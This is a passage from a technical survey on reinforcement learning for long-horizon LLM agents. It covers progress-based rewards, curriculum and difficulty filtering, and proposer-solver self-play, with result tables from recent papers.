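If φₖ is the number of points reached by the end of segment k, with φ₀ = 0, the reward for that segment is φₖ − φₖ₋₁. A point still counts as reached if the agent later undoes the work, so the agent can't earn it twice by repeating that work.

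For the leap-day bug, the points might be to reproduce the crash, find the first faulty function, find the second, patch both, and pass all the tests. An agent that does the first three and then runs out of turns earns 3. Another agent might spot the mistake at once, patch both functions without reproducing the crash, and pass the tests. Counting only the points it visited would penalise it for taking a better route. The method therefore treats a point as reached once the attempt has reached every point that depends on it. Passing the tests makes all the earlier points count, so this agent earns the full 5.

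This leaves the best policy unchanged. The segment rewards add up to the final count, which can't exceed the number of points, n. An attempt earns n only if it reaches the goal, so a policy averages n only if it reaches the goal every time. The policies that do so are the same ones that maximise the outcome reward.

The proof assumes that some policy reaches the goal every time. Without one, the two rewards can rank policies differently. Suppose the best available policies are a bold one, which solves a five-point task half the time and otherwise earns nothing, and a cautious one, which always earns four points but never solves the task. The bold policy scores higher on the outcome reward (0.5 against 0), but the cautious one scores higher when points are counted (4 against 2.5). A small model on a hard task with a tight turn limit could easily be in this position. Potential-based shaping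 would take the points back when an attempt ended in failure. Fu and colleagues give up this part of the guarantee by letting failed attempts keep their points, which is why a group of eight failures can still produce a gradient.

### How much noise progress rewards remove

Even when an outcome reward produces a gradient, most of it may be noise. Fu and colleagues measure this with the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the average of the gradient estimate in some direction divided by its standard deviation. Their theorem covers a task with n points, where the agent tries to reach one point per turn. Once the agent has reached everything a point depends on, it reaches that point with probability p, independently of the others.

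With an outcome reward, only complete successes contribute, and they occur with probability pⁿ. As n grows, the average gradient shrinks roughly like pⁿ, but its standard deviation shrinks only like the square root of that. The ratio therefore falls like p^(n/2). Averaging over m rollouts improves the ratio by √m, so the number of rollouts needed for a given ratio grows like 1/pⁿ. The last column applies the theorem's growth rates to a task that becomes four times as long:

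| Reward | Signal-to-noise ratio grows like | Rollouts needed for 40 points compared with 10, at p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | p^(n/2) | about 800 times as many |
| Share of points reached, one score for the whole attempt | 1/√n | 4 times as many |
| New points per turn, each point depending on the one before | constant | the same number |
| New points per turn, all points independent | √n | a quarter as many |

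Scoring each turn separately helps because a turn no longer receives credit or blame for what happened in the others. When the turns' scores are independent, a longer task gives a clearer signal, because each turn in an attempt is a separate small experiment.

The theorem assumes that p is the same for every point and that different turns contribute independently to the gradient. The 1/√n result also needs conditions that limit how strongly success on one point correlates with success on others. Under the main condition, the ratio for per-turn rewards never falls faster than 1/log n. Without it, the ratio can fall like 1/√n, which is still far slower than exponential decay. This can happen, for example, when many points depend on one that attempts rarely reach.

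When steps depend on earlier ones, the model learns the early steps first, even if the ratio is constant. At p = 0.8, an attempt reaches the fortieth point about once in 7,500 tries, so nearly all the signal is about the early points. The later points contribute little until the model has mastered the early ones, as happened with the Craftax agent's achievements.

### Results on long and nearly impossible problems

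Fu and colleagues tested the method on synthetic word problems from GSM-Infinite, which lets researchers set how many operations a problem needs. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with each reward for the same number of tokens:

| Reward | 8 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Outcome only | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Judge's rating of whether each segment is correct | 32.9% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
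| Points reached, one score per attempt | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Points reached, scored per segment | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

On the shortest problems, the outcome reward did slightly better than segment scores. On longer problems, the outcome reward barely improved on the base model, and on those with 24 operations, only segment scores helped much. Rewarding correct reasoning did badly at every length, perhaps because a segment can be correct without helping to reach the answer.

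The gain at 24 operations depends on two training choices. The 19.1% run added the outcome reward to the progress reward and did not divide advantages by the standard deviation. Success fell to 6.3% without the outcome reward and to 7.1% with the division restored, both lower than with the outcome reward alone.

A harder test used 382 competition problems from the set that Qu and colleagues assembled for POPE. Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed each one in all of 16 attempts, but had solved each at least once after reading ten paragraphs of a reference solution. Fu and colleagues trained it with a limit of 4,096 tokens, at which it never succeeded, then tested it on the problems with four times as many:

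| Training | pass@1 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 2.3% |
| GRPO, outcome reward | 0.4% | 2.3% |
| POPE (starting from part of the solution) | 1.2% | 6.3% |
| Progress reward, no credit for skipped points | 2.1% | 9.3% |
| Progress reward, full method | 3.5% | 14.8% |

About 95% of attempts contributed to training with the progress reward, compared with about 0.2% with the outcome reward. The improvement is real but small, since the model still fails more than 96% of the time. The comparison with POPE is also not quite fair, because this version of POPE always supplied one paragraph of the solution, while Qu and colleagues searched for the shortest opening that led to a success. The problems here were chosen because ten paragraphs were enough for the model to succeed.

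Doubling the training limit to 8,192 tokens did not clearly help. Pass@1 was 3.9% and pass@8 was 12.5%, and the model's answers became much shorter. Fu and colleagues suspect that the model learned to guess early once it could just barely finish within the limit. At 4,096 tokens it could never finish, so all its reward came from intermediate points. This means the proof about optimal policies did not apply to their most successful run.

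The benefit for new problems is less clear. After training on an easier collection, the model solved more problems from the 2025 HMMT contest than it did after ordinary GRPO (37.9% versus 35.4%), but fewer from AIME (53.5% versus 56.0%).

If the judge counts a lemma as reached when the model merely states it, training will also reward unproved claims. Fu and colleagues suggest a way to check the judge without human labels. They give the model longer and longer openings of a reference solution, measure how often it goes on to solve the problem, and see whether the judge's count rises in proportion. Choosing the judge's prompt this way raised the rank correlation between the judge's count and the measured success rate from 0.77 to 0.86. They haven't tried the method on software agents, where a judge would have to follow much longer attempts.

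### Finding the turns that mattered

Without a reference solution, a developer can still divide the credit for a success more carefully. Ordinary GRPO credits every turn of a successful repair equally. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem with a method called HCAPO. After a success, HCAPO adds the final outcome to the model's prompt and measures the probability the model now assigns to each of its earlier actions. It divides this probability by the average for the attempt, keeps the ratio within set limits, and multiplies the final reward by it. For example, an action with a hindsight probability of 0.9 in an attempt that averages 0.6 gets 1.5 times the reward. HCAPO adds this signal to the usual GRPO advantage.

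With Qwen2.5-7B, HCAPO solved 91.4% of ALFWorld's household tasks and 73.8% of WebShop's shopping tasks, compared with 77.6% and 66.1% for GRPO. On WebShop, the agent also learned to finish in about 5.8 steps instead of 7.8. The re-scoring took only 8.3% of training time, because the model reads its old actions without generating new text. GiGPO, which compares actions that different attempts took from the same state, did almost as well (90.8% and 72.8%). Tan and colleagues took the baseline results from earlier papers. Since HCAPO multiplies the final reward, it helps the agent learn more from successful attempts but can't help when every attempt fails.

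### Discouraging repetition

A reward for exploring can give failed attempts different scores without needing a solution or partial test results. In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026) subtract 1/40 of the reward for success each time the environment returns a response that has already appeared in the same attempt. A failed attempt with 30 repeats therefore scores −0.75, and one with 10 repeats scores −0.25. New observations add nothing to the score. The more obvious method, a bonus for each new state, would let an agent gain reward by wandering through irrelevant places.

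A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained using PPO with a penalty reached 94.0% on ALFWorld, compared with a published 86.7% for GiGPO. A cleaner test compared two PPO agents that differed only in the penalty, each after 100 training steps. In rooms not seen during training, the agent with the penalty repeated observations in 36.6% of steps, compared with 61.8% for the agent without it, and found the object it needed in 85.9% of attempts, compared with 64.8%. It also completed more tasks.

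This penalty is not potential-based, so it can change which policy is best. A software agent that reruns the tests after tidying its code is penalized if it sees the same report of success as before, even though the check was useful. Dupty and colleagues detect repeats by matching text exactly, which suits ALFWorld's fixed phrases. But on a command line that prints the time with every result, no two responses would match, so the penalty would never apply.

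The developer can also restrict such a signal to groups in which every attempt fails. *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) does this with coverage of newly visited states, and leaves mixed groups unchanged. Adding this method to GiGPO raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's success rate on ALFWorld from 86.7% to 92.2%. Most of the gain came from task types that the base model almost never solved.

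### When more rollouts would do instead

Pu and colleagues argue that large enough groups make denser rewards unnecessary, and that an outcome reward gives the model no proxy to optimize. Their evidence comes from the CANOPY recipe, which uses groups of 32. Partial credit wasn't needed there, since performance fell by 1.8 points when they added it.

This doesn't show that partial credit only compensates for small groups. If it does, it should help in groups of eight, but Pu and colleagues did not test partial credit with groups of that size. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (2026) gives some evidence that more rollouts can't always replace better credit. On ALFWorld, GiGPO improved as its groups grew from 4 to 10 attempts, but at every size it performed worse than a method that filters out unreliable turn-level credit. Groups of 10 are still too small to settle the question.

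The two views are compatible once we account for the base model's success rate. The CANOPY model already solved more than a fifth of the test tasks before training, so its groups soon contained successes. On the HAS puzzles, the success rate was so low that reaching 80% signal coverage would take at least about 6,900 attempts per puzzle, and Sun and colleagues made only 16. Nobody has shown that such a large group would fail, but a few hundred steps of partial credit took far less computation. The GSM-Infinite results show both cases in one experiment, where the outcome reward was competitive on short problems but failed on long ones.

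The developer can therefore use the pilot described earlier to choose the reward as well as the group size. If groups of a practical size will usually contain a success, the outcome reward is the safer choice. If they won't, partial credit is worth trying, preferably after comparing the highest total a failed attempt could earn with the lowest a success could. During training, the developer should log complete successes separately from the partial reward, and switch to the outcome reward once complete successes begin to recur. If the partial reward levels off before any complete success, as it did on the PREPEND puzzles, more steps with the same reward are unlikely to help, and the model probably needs hints or easier tasks first.

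## Choosing and ordering tasks by difficulty

The developer's collection may already include the easier tasks that an agent needs. A curriculum is a rule for choosing which tasks to train on, and in what order, as the model improves. The simplest curriculum uses only the success rates from a pilot.

### Why success rates near one half give the most signal

A pass-or-fail reward r is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Squaring leaves 0 and 1 unchanged, so the average of r² is also p, and the variance is

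average of r² − (average of r)² = p − p² = p(1 − p).

If a rollout earns a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the agent succeeds with probability p, the variance of the reward is p(1 − p). The variance peaks at 0.25 when p is one half. It falls to 0.16 at a success rate of 20%, to about 0.05 at 5%, and to zero when the agent always fails or always succeeds. The average policy gradient is the covariance between the reward and the gradient of the rollout's log-probability. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so a reward that hardly varies can produce only a small gradient.

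*Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Hong and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger claim that the KL divergence between the base model and the optimal policy is at least p(1 − p)/(2β²) for every β. This is wrong for small β. At p = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the divergence is 4.3, below the claimed minimum of 12.5. With that β, the divergence is largest at a success rate of about 10%, so fairly hard tasks leave the most room for improvement. Tasks of middling difficulty have the advantage that their signal takes fewer rollouts to collect.

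The filter itself raised benchmark scores in their experiments. They made 16 attempts at each mathematics problem, kept the problem only if its success rate fell within a chosen band, and continued until they had 16 problems for an update. Without a filter, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 26.3% on five benchmarks. Dropping only the uniform groups gave 27.3%, and keeping problems with success rates between 30% and 70% gave 30.1%. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the 30–70% band raised the average from 39.6% to 41.8%.

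Filters that removed problems from only one end of the difficulty range scored between 23.8% and 25.9%, worse than no filter. This is hard to explain, since one of them dropped only groups in which every attempt failed. Some of the gap may be noise, because a single problem on AIME, one of the five benchmarks, moves the average by 0.7 points.

A skipped problem still uses 16 attempts. Filtering to the narrowest band, 40–60%, beat the best unfiltered result in less than half as many updates, but it discarded so many rollouts that training could take longer overall.

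### Five tasks over three rounds

Suppose a developer has five repair tasks and makes 16 attempts at each before every round of training. The rule is to skip tasks with 0 or 16 successes and train on the rest. The table gives invented success counts:

| Task | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a misspelled error message | 16, skip | 16, skip | 16, skip |
| Repair a function, given the faulty line | 9, train | 14, train | 16, skip |
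| Find and repair the leap-day bug in one function | 3, train | 8, train | 13, train |
| Repair the same bug across two modules | 0, skip | 2, train | 7, train |
| Replace the program's whole date library | 0, skip | 0, skip | 1, train |

In round 1, the second task has the highest estimated variance (0.25). By round 2, its variance has fallen to 0.11 and the third task has the highest. If, after round 1, the developer had permanently removed the tasks with no successes, the two hardest would never have entered training. The first pilot also made only 16 attempts at each task, so it may have recorded no successes on tasks the agent could sometimes solve.

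Re-testing matters because a success rate shows whether a task gives a signal now but poorly predicts how that will change (*Where Groups Split*, 2026). When Bae and colleagues filtered problems once, before training, average scores ranged from 26.3% to 28.4%, depending on the method. Applying the same 20–80% band throughout training gave 29.8%.

The agent becomes able to solve the two-module repair before training on it, because that repair shares steps with the easier ones. Suppose a task has four such steps and the agent completes each 30% of the time. It succeeds in 0.8% of rollouts, and signal coverage for a group of eight rollouts is 6%. If practice on short tasks raises the success rate on each step to 80%, the agent succeeds in 41% of rollouts and coverage rises to 98%.

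Some evidence suggests that long agent tasks are built from familiar parts in this way. Zhu and colleagues found that a base model assigns the individual actions in a trained agent's successful rollouts about the same probability as its own actions, but assigns the complete rollouts a far lower probability than the trained model does.

### Chaining short problems into long ones

*h1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) builds long problems by chaining short questions from GSM8K, because short problems are easier to find than long ones. The answer to each question becomes a number in the next. In one example, the first answer is the $10 a babysitter earns. The second question prices a wallet at ten times that answer and asks how much more money its buyer needs. That amount becomes the number of pages in a letter in the third question. The model is rewarded only for the last answer.

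They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct in five stages of 200 steps, lengthening the chain from one question to five. The other trained models in the table used the same amount of computation:

| Training | 1 question | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 6.7% | 3.6% |
| Single questions only | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Chains of five only | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
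| All lengths mixed | 82.8% | 12.7% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| One to five in stages | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 18.8% | 9.8% |

If errors were independent, a model that answers 82.8% of single questions would solve 68.5% of two-question chains. The untrained model solved 35.1%, so chains must require something that single questions don't, such as carrying a value forward. This would explain why training on single questions barely helped with chains. Each stage also prepared the model for the next. Training on chains of up to three questions raised success on four-question chains from 6.7% to 15.6%. In groups of eight, that would raise signal coverage from 43% to 74%.

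The gains carried over to some other problems. Success on the 2024 AIME contest rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, compared with 6.9% after ordinary training on GSM8K. Success on propositional logic rose from 22.9% to 47.1%, while ordinary training lowered it to 12.4%. Geometry scores fell slightly. Motwani and colleagues also found that a curriculum with fewer long chains could do as well as one with equal numbers of chains of each length, but it needed more training computation.

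The run on mixed lengths ended far below the untrained model on chains of two. The untrained model could already solve these a third of the time, so a lack of successes can't explain the drop. Something else probably went wrong, which makes this run a weak baseline for judging whether task order matters.

The work above all concerns math problems answered in a single response. *ToolVerse* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents, with tasks in which the output of one tool call feeds into later ones.

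### Whether the order matters

*Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (Mordig, Opedal et al., 2026) compared training in easy-to-hard order with training in random order on arithmetic and logic problems, using the same number of updates, and found no consistent difference. For example, Llama-3.2-1B initially solved 4% of word problems that combined ten quantities. After GRPO on problems with two to ten quantities, it solved 94% of the ten-quantity problems with either order. On problems with 16 or more quantities, it solved 53% after random training and 52% after ordered training.

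The random mixture also contained easy problems, which gave the model a signal from the start. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* proves a related result for functions built by repeated composition. Training on the hardest examples alone can take exponentially many samples, but a polynomial number is enough if easier examples are included, whether they come first or are mixed with the harder ones.

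Including easy tasks therefore seems to matter more than putting them first. Order can still affect how much computation training takes, a question Mordig and colleagues leave open. In a random mixture, rollouts on hard tasks produce no gradient until the model has improved on easier ones. This probably wastes more computation when training agents, since failed attempts at hard tasks are often the longest.

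### What the proofs assume

Bu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning*, prove that a curriculum can turn an exponential sample requirement into a polynomial one. In their model, a solution consists of k choices, each among about d options, followed by a decision to stop. Only one path is correct. The base model chooses evenly, so it finds that path with a probability of about 1/dᵏ⁺¹. The argument has four steps:

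1. Training has to distinguish the right first choice from the wrong ones by its effect on the average reward.
2. With one reward at the end, the right first choice helps only if every later choice is also right. It therefore raises the average reward by only about 1/dᵏ⁺¹.
3. Wrong paths sometimes earn the reward by luck, which adds noise. Detecting a difference of size δ through this noise takes about 1/δ² samples, so direct training needs at least about d²ᵏ⁺².
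4. A curriculum first rewards the correct result after one choice. This difference is about 1/d, so detecting it takes about d² samples. Each later stage adds one choice to those already learned, so all k + 1 stages together take about (k + 1)d².

The same bound holds if the developer instead supplies most of the solution as a hint and shortens the hint at each stage. For d = 8 and k = 3, the formulas give about 17 million samples for direct training and 256 for a curriculum, ignoring constants and logarithms. In a simulation of that size, direct training needed 1.6 million samples and each curriculum needed 76.

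The proof assumes that the base model spreads its choices evenly and already performs each operation correctly, and that intermediate results can be checked. Real agents strongly favour familiar actions, so their probability of choosing the right one may be much lower than 1/d. In software repair, hidden tests usually check only the finished patch. Gains on three real benchmarks were much smaller than in the simulation. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's average single-attempt score was 4.7% after ordinary GRPO, 6.4% with increasing depth and 5.7% with shrinking hints.

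A learner can also choose its own tasks. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyses an algorithm that works in rounds. In each round, a verifier identifies prompts that the models trained so far get wrong. The algorithm samples solutions to some of these prompts from the base model and trains another model on the correct ones. At the end, all the models vote on each answer.

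Suppose the base model produces the correct solution to each prompt with probability at least 1/C, and the target error rate is ε. Without prompt selection, training needs about 1/ε prompts and about C sampled solutions for each, so the total number of samples grows like C/ε. With selection, only a limited number of prompts need about C samples each, and the total grows like C + 1/ε. For C = 1,000 and ε = 1%, C/ε is 100,000 and C + 1/ε is 1,100. Both figures leave out logarithms and a factor for the complexity of the model.

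This result requires a perfect verifier and a base model that gives every prompt's correct solution a probability of at least 1/C. On long agent tasks, C can grow exponentially with task length, and the algorithm stops attempting prompts that the base model doesn't cover. Faulty tests would also be especially harmful, because a learner that concentrates on its failures would keep returning to tasks that no patch can pass.

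A sequel, *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026), weakens the coverage requirement. It divides a long computation into blocks and shows that the base model needs good coverage only of a single block. In the earlier example with 40 subgoals, each reached 80% of the time, the model almost never completes the whole task but completes a block of ten about once in nine attempts. The proof assumes that the current state contains everything needed for later steps, and that the verifier can check the result at any step. Both assumptions can fail for a repair agent, because it may depend on something it read many turns ago and there is often no test for a half-finished repair.

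Motwani and colleagues derive a rule for when to lengthen the chain. To complete H steps with probability c, the model should first reach a reliability of about 1 + ln(c)/H on each step. For 20 steps and a 50% success rate, that is about 97%. They didn't follow this rule in their experiment, where they lengthened the chain after 200 training steps, when the model solved only 56% of two-question chains.

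### How curricula fail, and what the logs show

A filter can easily misjudge a task's difficulty from eight attempts. *DRIFT* (2026) recommends a success-rate band of 20–80% for groups of eight, because at least four in five groups will then contain both successes and failures. But a task with a true success rate of 30% would appear to fall outside this band about a quarter of the time, and one with a true rate of 10% would appear to fall inside it about a fifth of the time. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) reports a check on problems that a model had solved exactly once in eight attempts. In 128 new attempts per problem, the success rate was below one in eight for 24 of 50 problems from one dataset and 15 of 50 from another.

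In the logs, tasks move in and out of the band without a trend. The average reward in filtered batches also stays near one half by construction, so it can't measure progress. One remedy is to pool results from earlier rounds, as *MaPP* (2026) does with a Beta distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a success rate. Starting from a uniform prior, one success in eight attempts gives an estimate of 20%, and three more successes in the next eight raise it to 28%. Older results should count for less because the model has changed since then.

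**Overtraining on medium-difficulty tasks.** A filter may keep selecting the same medium-difficulty tasks long after the model has learned most of what it can from them. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports that the kind of interference between problems that Cheng and colleagues found also occurs without a filter. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that training made some unsolved problems solvable within 256 attempts, but others stopped being solvable within that limit, including some of the newly solved ones. In the logs, average success typically rises while pass@k at large k falls on a fixed test set. Counting the tasks that enter and leave the solved set reveals losses that aren't visible in the average.

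**Forgetting.** If the model forgets a task that the filter skips, the training reward won't show it, because skipped tasks produce no rollouts for training. *ReSI-Math* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on one problem at a time. When training returned to the first problem, success on it rose from 11 of 16 attempts to all 16, but success on a family of problems that the model had already mastered fell from 64 of 64 to 23 of 64. A developer can detect forgetting by regularly re-testing a fixed sample of mastered tasks, and can then resume training on any where success has fallen.

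Preventing all forgetting may also limit what the model learns. Training on easy problems can impede learning on hard ones, as in Qu and colleagues' unguided runs. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) links this to models staying close to their starting point. Moving further away can let models solve problems they previously couldn't, while causing them to forget easier ones.

A collection may contain many tasks that the agent always solves and many that it never solves, with almost nothing between. This gap can greatly increase the training effort, because Bu and colleagues' analysis shows that the total depends mainly on the most difficult stage. For example, if three stages each multiply the difficulty by 100 and take about 100 attempts, the whole curriculum takes about 300 attempts. Without the middle stage, the last jump alone takes about 10,000.

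As a training run runs short of tasks of intermediate difficulty, success rates on individual tasks cluster near 0 and 1. Fewer groups of rollouts contain both successes and failures, so filtering for such groups takes more and more rollouts to fill a batch. Average reward can stay high because the mastered tasks dominate it. The developer can add hints or partial credit to the hard tasks, chain easy ones together, or have a model write new tasks of intermediate difficulty.

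## Letting agents generate their own tasks

When a collection runs out of tasks of intermediate difficulty, a developer can have a model write new ones. In proposer-solver training, the proposer writes tasks and the solver attempts them. Both usually start as copies of the same base model, and in some systems they are one model with two different prompts. Each round has four steps:

1. The proposer writes a batch of tasks, each with a way to check the answer.
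2. A filter discards invalid tasks, such as programs that crash.
3. The solver attempts each remaining task several times and learns from the results.
4. The proposer earns a reward that depends on the solver's success rate, p. A common choice is 1 − 2|p − 0.5|, which peaks where the solver's own rewards vary most.

For example, the proposer might take a working date module and delete the lines that handle 29 February. The filter runs the tests and confirms that at least one now fails. The proposer receives a reward of 1 if the solver repairs the module in four of eight attempts, 0.25 if the solver succeeds in only one, and 0 if it always or never succeeds. Deleting the lines takes one edit, but working out what is missing may take thirty turns, so a proposer can set tasks that it could not reliably solve itself.

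The idea of letting agents generate their own tasks is older than language-model agents. *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (Zhou, Levine and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method called asymmetric self-play, in which one agent acts in an environment and a second tries to reach the same end state. The first agent gets more reward for actions that are hard to imitate. Absolute Zero (2025) applied this loop to a language model that wrote and solved its own programming puzzles, with a code executor checking the answers.

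### Designs for agents that use tools

In Zhou and colleagues' method, the model first tries out the tools, for instance to see which orders are in a shop's database. It then writes a task consisting of an instruction, a function that checks the result, an example solution and three examples of failure. The method keeps the task only if the function accepts the solution and rejects all three failures.

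Most generated tasks are filtered out. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote tasks for an online shop, 47.7% had a checking function that ran. Requiring the function to accept the example solution left 9.5%, and also requiring it to reject the failure cases left 5.2%. Zhou and colleagues inspected 50 attempts by hand for each version of the filter. The example solutions removed many impossible tasks but favoured functions that accept almost anything, since these accept even a wrong solution. The failure cases removed those functions. Many attempts still failed unfairly, mostly because the instruction left out necessary information, such as which of several recent orders to return.

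The same model then attempted 800 of its own tasks and trained on its successful rollouts. Its average success rate across four settings from two benchmarks, M³ToolEval and Tau-Bench, rose from 12.0% to 23.5%. Web browsing accounted for more than 60% of that gain (16.2% to 44.9%), while success on airline bookings rose only slightly (2.5% to 4.2%). With only 200 tasks, collecting more rollouts raised success on the training tasks but slightly lowered it on the test tasks. This design implements only part of the loop, because the proposer's weights never change and it gets no reward for the difficulty of its tasks.

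Xia, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Agent0*, train the proposer as well. Its reward combines three terms:

- **Uncertainty:** 1 − 2|p̂ − 0.5|, where p̂ is the share of ten solver answers that match the most common one.
- **Tool use:** an amount that grows with the number of times the solver runs code, up to four.
- **Repetition:** a penalty proportional to the share of the batch that consists of similarly worded tasks.

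The system has no correct answers, so the solver treats the most common answer to each task as the correct label and trains on it. It uses tasks where p̂, the share of answers that match the label, is between 0.3 and 0.8. When p̂ is 0.3, seven in ten answers disagree with the label and the label may be wrong, so the method gives tasks near this limit less weight.

After three rounds of training, Qwen3-8B-Base's average on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 49.2% to 58.2%. Giving the untrained model the same code interpreter accounts for 4.0 of those 9.0 points. Later proposers wrote harder tasks. The first-round solver solved 64% of the first round's tasks and 51% of the third's. With an untrained proposer, the mathematics average was 46.8%, lower than before any training, so badly chosen tasks can apparently lower performance.

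*CuES* (Mai, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) starts from the environment instead. An agent explores without a goal, preferring actions it has not yet tried in similar states. A language model then reads stretches of consecutive steps and describes what they achieved as a task. If the agent logged in to a music app, listed the genres and followed an artist, the task might be to follow an artist in a given genre. Another agent attempts each proposed task, and a judge accepts the task only if the attempt succeeds. In the default setting, 62% of candidates passed on AppWorld but only 17% on WebShop. Finally, CuES creates easier versions of the accepted tasks by adding hints.

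Training on these tasks raised Qwen2.5-14B's average success rate from 11.8% to 45.5% on AppWorld, from 25.7% to 63.6% on WebShop and from 25.7% to 43.0% on BFCL. But a different model, qwen-plus-latest, generated the tasks, so Qwen2.5-14B did not teach itself. Mai and colleagues report no training run on the benchmarks' original tasks, so it is unclear whether the generated tasks are as good for training.

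Self-play SWE-RL (2025) applies the loop to software repair. One role inserts bugs into a working repository and the other repairs them. According to *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (Wolf, Watts and colleagues, 2026), the reward for a bug peaks when the solver's success rate is near the middle of the range. Wolf and colleagues built their own bug-writing agent, with a filter that accepts a bug if the patch applies, the test files are unchanged, the tests still run, and at least one test that used to pass now fails. Repair suits this kind of training because the repository supplies both the code to modify and the tests to check it, so the filter does not rely on the proposer's judgement. However, the filter can only accept bugs that an existing test detects.

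### Early saturation and shrinking variety

*Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gains can run out quickly. Its proposer writes a user's request, a list of tools and the correct tool call. The proposer earns the full difficulty reward if the solver succeeds in two to six of eight attempts, and gradually less outside that range. After three rounds, Qwen2.5-1.5B's average score on five tool-calling benchmarks had risen from 24.9% to 47.8%. The 3-billion-parameter version's score rose only from 44.0% to 48.5%.

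When Acikgoz and colleagues extended training to five rounds, the smaller models usually peaked around the third and then levelled off or declined, while the 3-billion-parameter model was still improving. The researchers suggest that small models reach the limit of what they know sooner, after which the proposer and solver settle into a stable match. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) reports similar curves for a related method, in which models train on their own answers to mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 45.3 to 50.6 by the third round, and further rounds added little or lowered it.

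Two ablations in *Tool-R0* show how much the proposer's learning contributes. With the proposer's weights frozen, the 1.5-billion-parameter solver still reached 41.7%, so about three-quarters of the gain came simply from practising on generated tasks. When the proposer and solver shared one set of weights, the solver reached only 30.4%. Acikgoz and colleagues think the two roles' rewards pulled the shared weights in conflicting directions.

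Proposers also tend to settle on a few kinds of task, because training makes a kind of task more common once it brings high reward. When Wolf and colleagues trained a proposer to write programming puzzles for a 3-billion-parameter solver, the share of puzzles about sorting and ordering rose from 32% to 74%. The puzzles were still well matched to the solver's ability, so a developer who monitored only difficulty would not have noticed the change.

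### What happens without a filter

*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the filter or the reward keeps the loop stable. The proposer wrote a Python function and an input, and the solver predicted the output. One Qwen3-4B-Base model played both roles. The filter ran each program twice and admitted it to the training pool only if both runs finished with the same output. Without the filter, every correctly formatted response entered the pool.

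The solver's reward was either 1 for the true output or the share of its 16 answers that agreed with the one in question. The proposer's reward was 1 minus the solver's success rate, measured against either the true output or the output that the proposer itself had claimed. The researchers repeated the experiment in a tiny artificial language in which every valid program has exactly one integer as its output:

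| Filter | Solver's reward | Proposer's reference | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | True output | True output | 71% | 61% |
| On | Agreement | True output | 67% | 63% |
| On | Agreement | Own claim | 67% | 60% |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | True output | Own claim | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | Agreement | True output | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Agreement | Own claim | 0.7% | 18% |
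| Before training | | | 14% | 53% |

In Python, every run with the filter learned and every run without it collapsed, whatever the reward. Without the filter, the two solver rewards failed for different reasons. A solver rewarded for agreeing with itself can get the maximum reward by giving the same wrong answer every time. Within about 200 steps, the unfiltered solvers with this reward agreed with themselves almost perfectly and were almost always wrong. The reward for giving the true output failed because some programs have no single true output, for example when the output depends on the random order in which Python stores a set. As these programs filled the training pool, the reward stopped carrying useful information.

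Results from the artificial language, which rules out ambiguous programs by design, support this explanation. Without a filter, solvers trained on true outputs stayed near their starting accuracy, while those trained on agreement still got worse. A filter is therefore less important when the environment guarantees that each task has one clear answer.

Pu, Weng and colleagues call the collapse irreversible. This is plausible given their explanation of the agreement runs, that the reward gives no gradient once all 16 answers match. But they never restored the filter after a collapse to see whether the model would recover.

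When the filter admitted 20% of the programs that should have failed, accuracy on the training task was still 65%. At 40%, accuracy was 0.4%, but the average over a mixture of benchmarks remained slightly above its starting value, so a developer who looked only at that average would have missed the collapse. In another run, the filter was strict until step 150 and then admitted 5% of the programs that should have failed. By step 500, accuracy was 48%, compared with 69% when the filter stayed strict. The same leak from the start lowered accuracy by less than a point, so chance differences between runs may explain part of the gap.

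Even with the strict filter, the loop eventually stalled. Late in training, fewer than 1% of proposals entered the pool. The solver learned quickly for about 160 steps while new tasks arrived, then more slowly from old ones, and it stopped improving after about step 440.

### The paradox of the grounded proposer

In Python without a filter, when the solver trained on agreement, the collapse was faster with a proposer that had access to true outputs than with one that relied on its own claims. One would expect access to true outputs to make the proposer safer, so Pu, Weng and colleagues call this result the grounded proposer paradox.

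They attribute this to the kind of task each proposer writes. A proposer scored against true outputs mostly writes clean, well-structured programs. A solver trained on agreement converges most easily on one answer for such programs, and it is rewarded whether or not that answer is right. Better tasks therefore make the solver learn faster to agree on answers that may be wrong.

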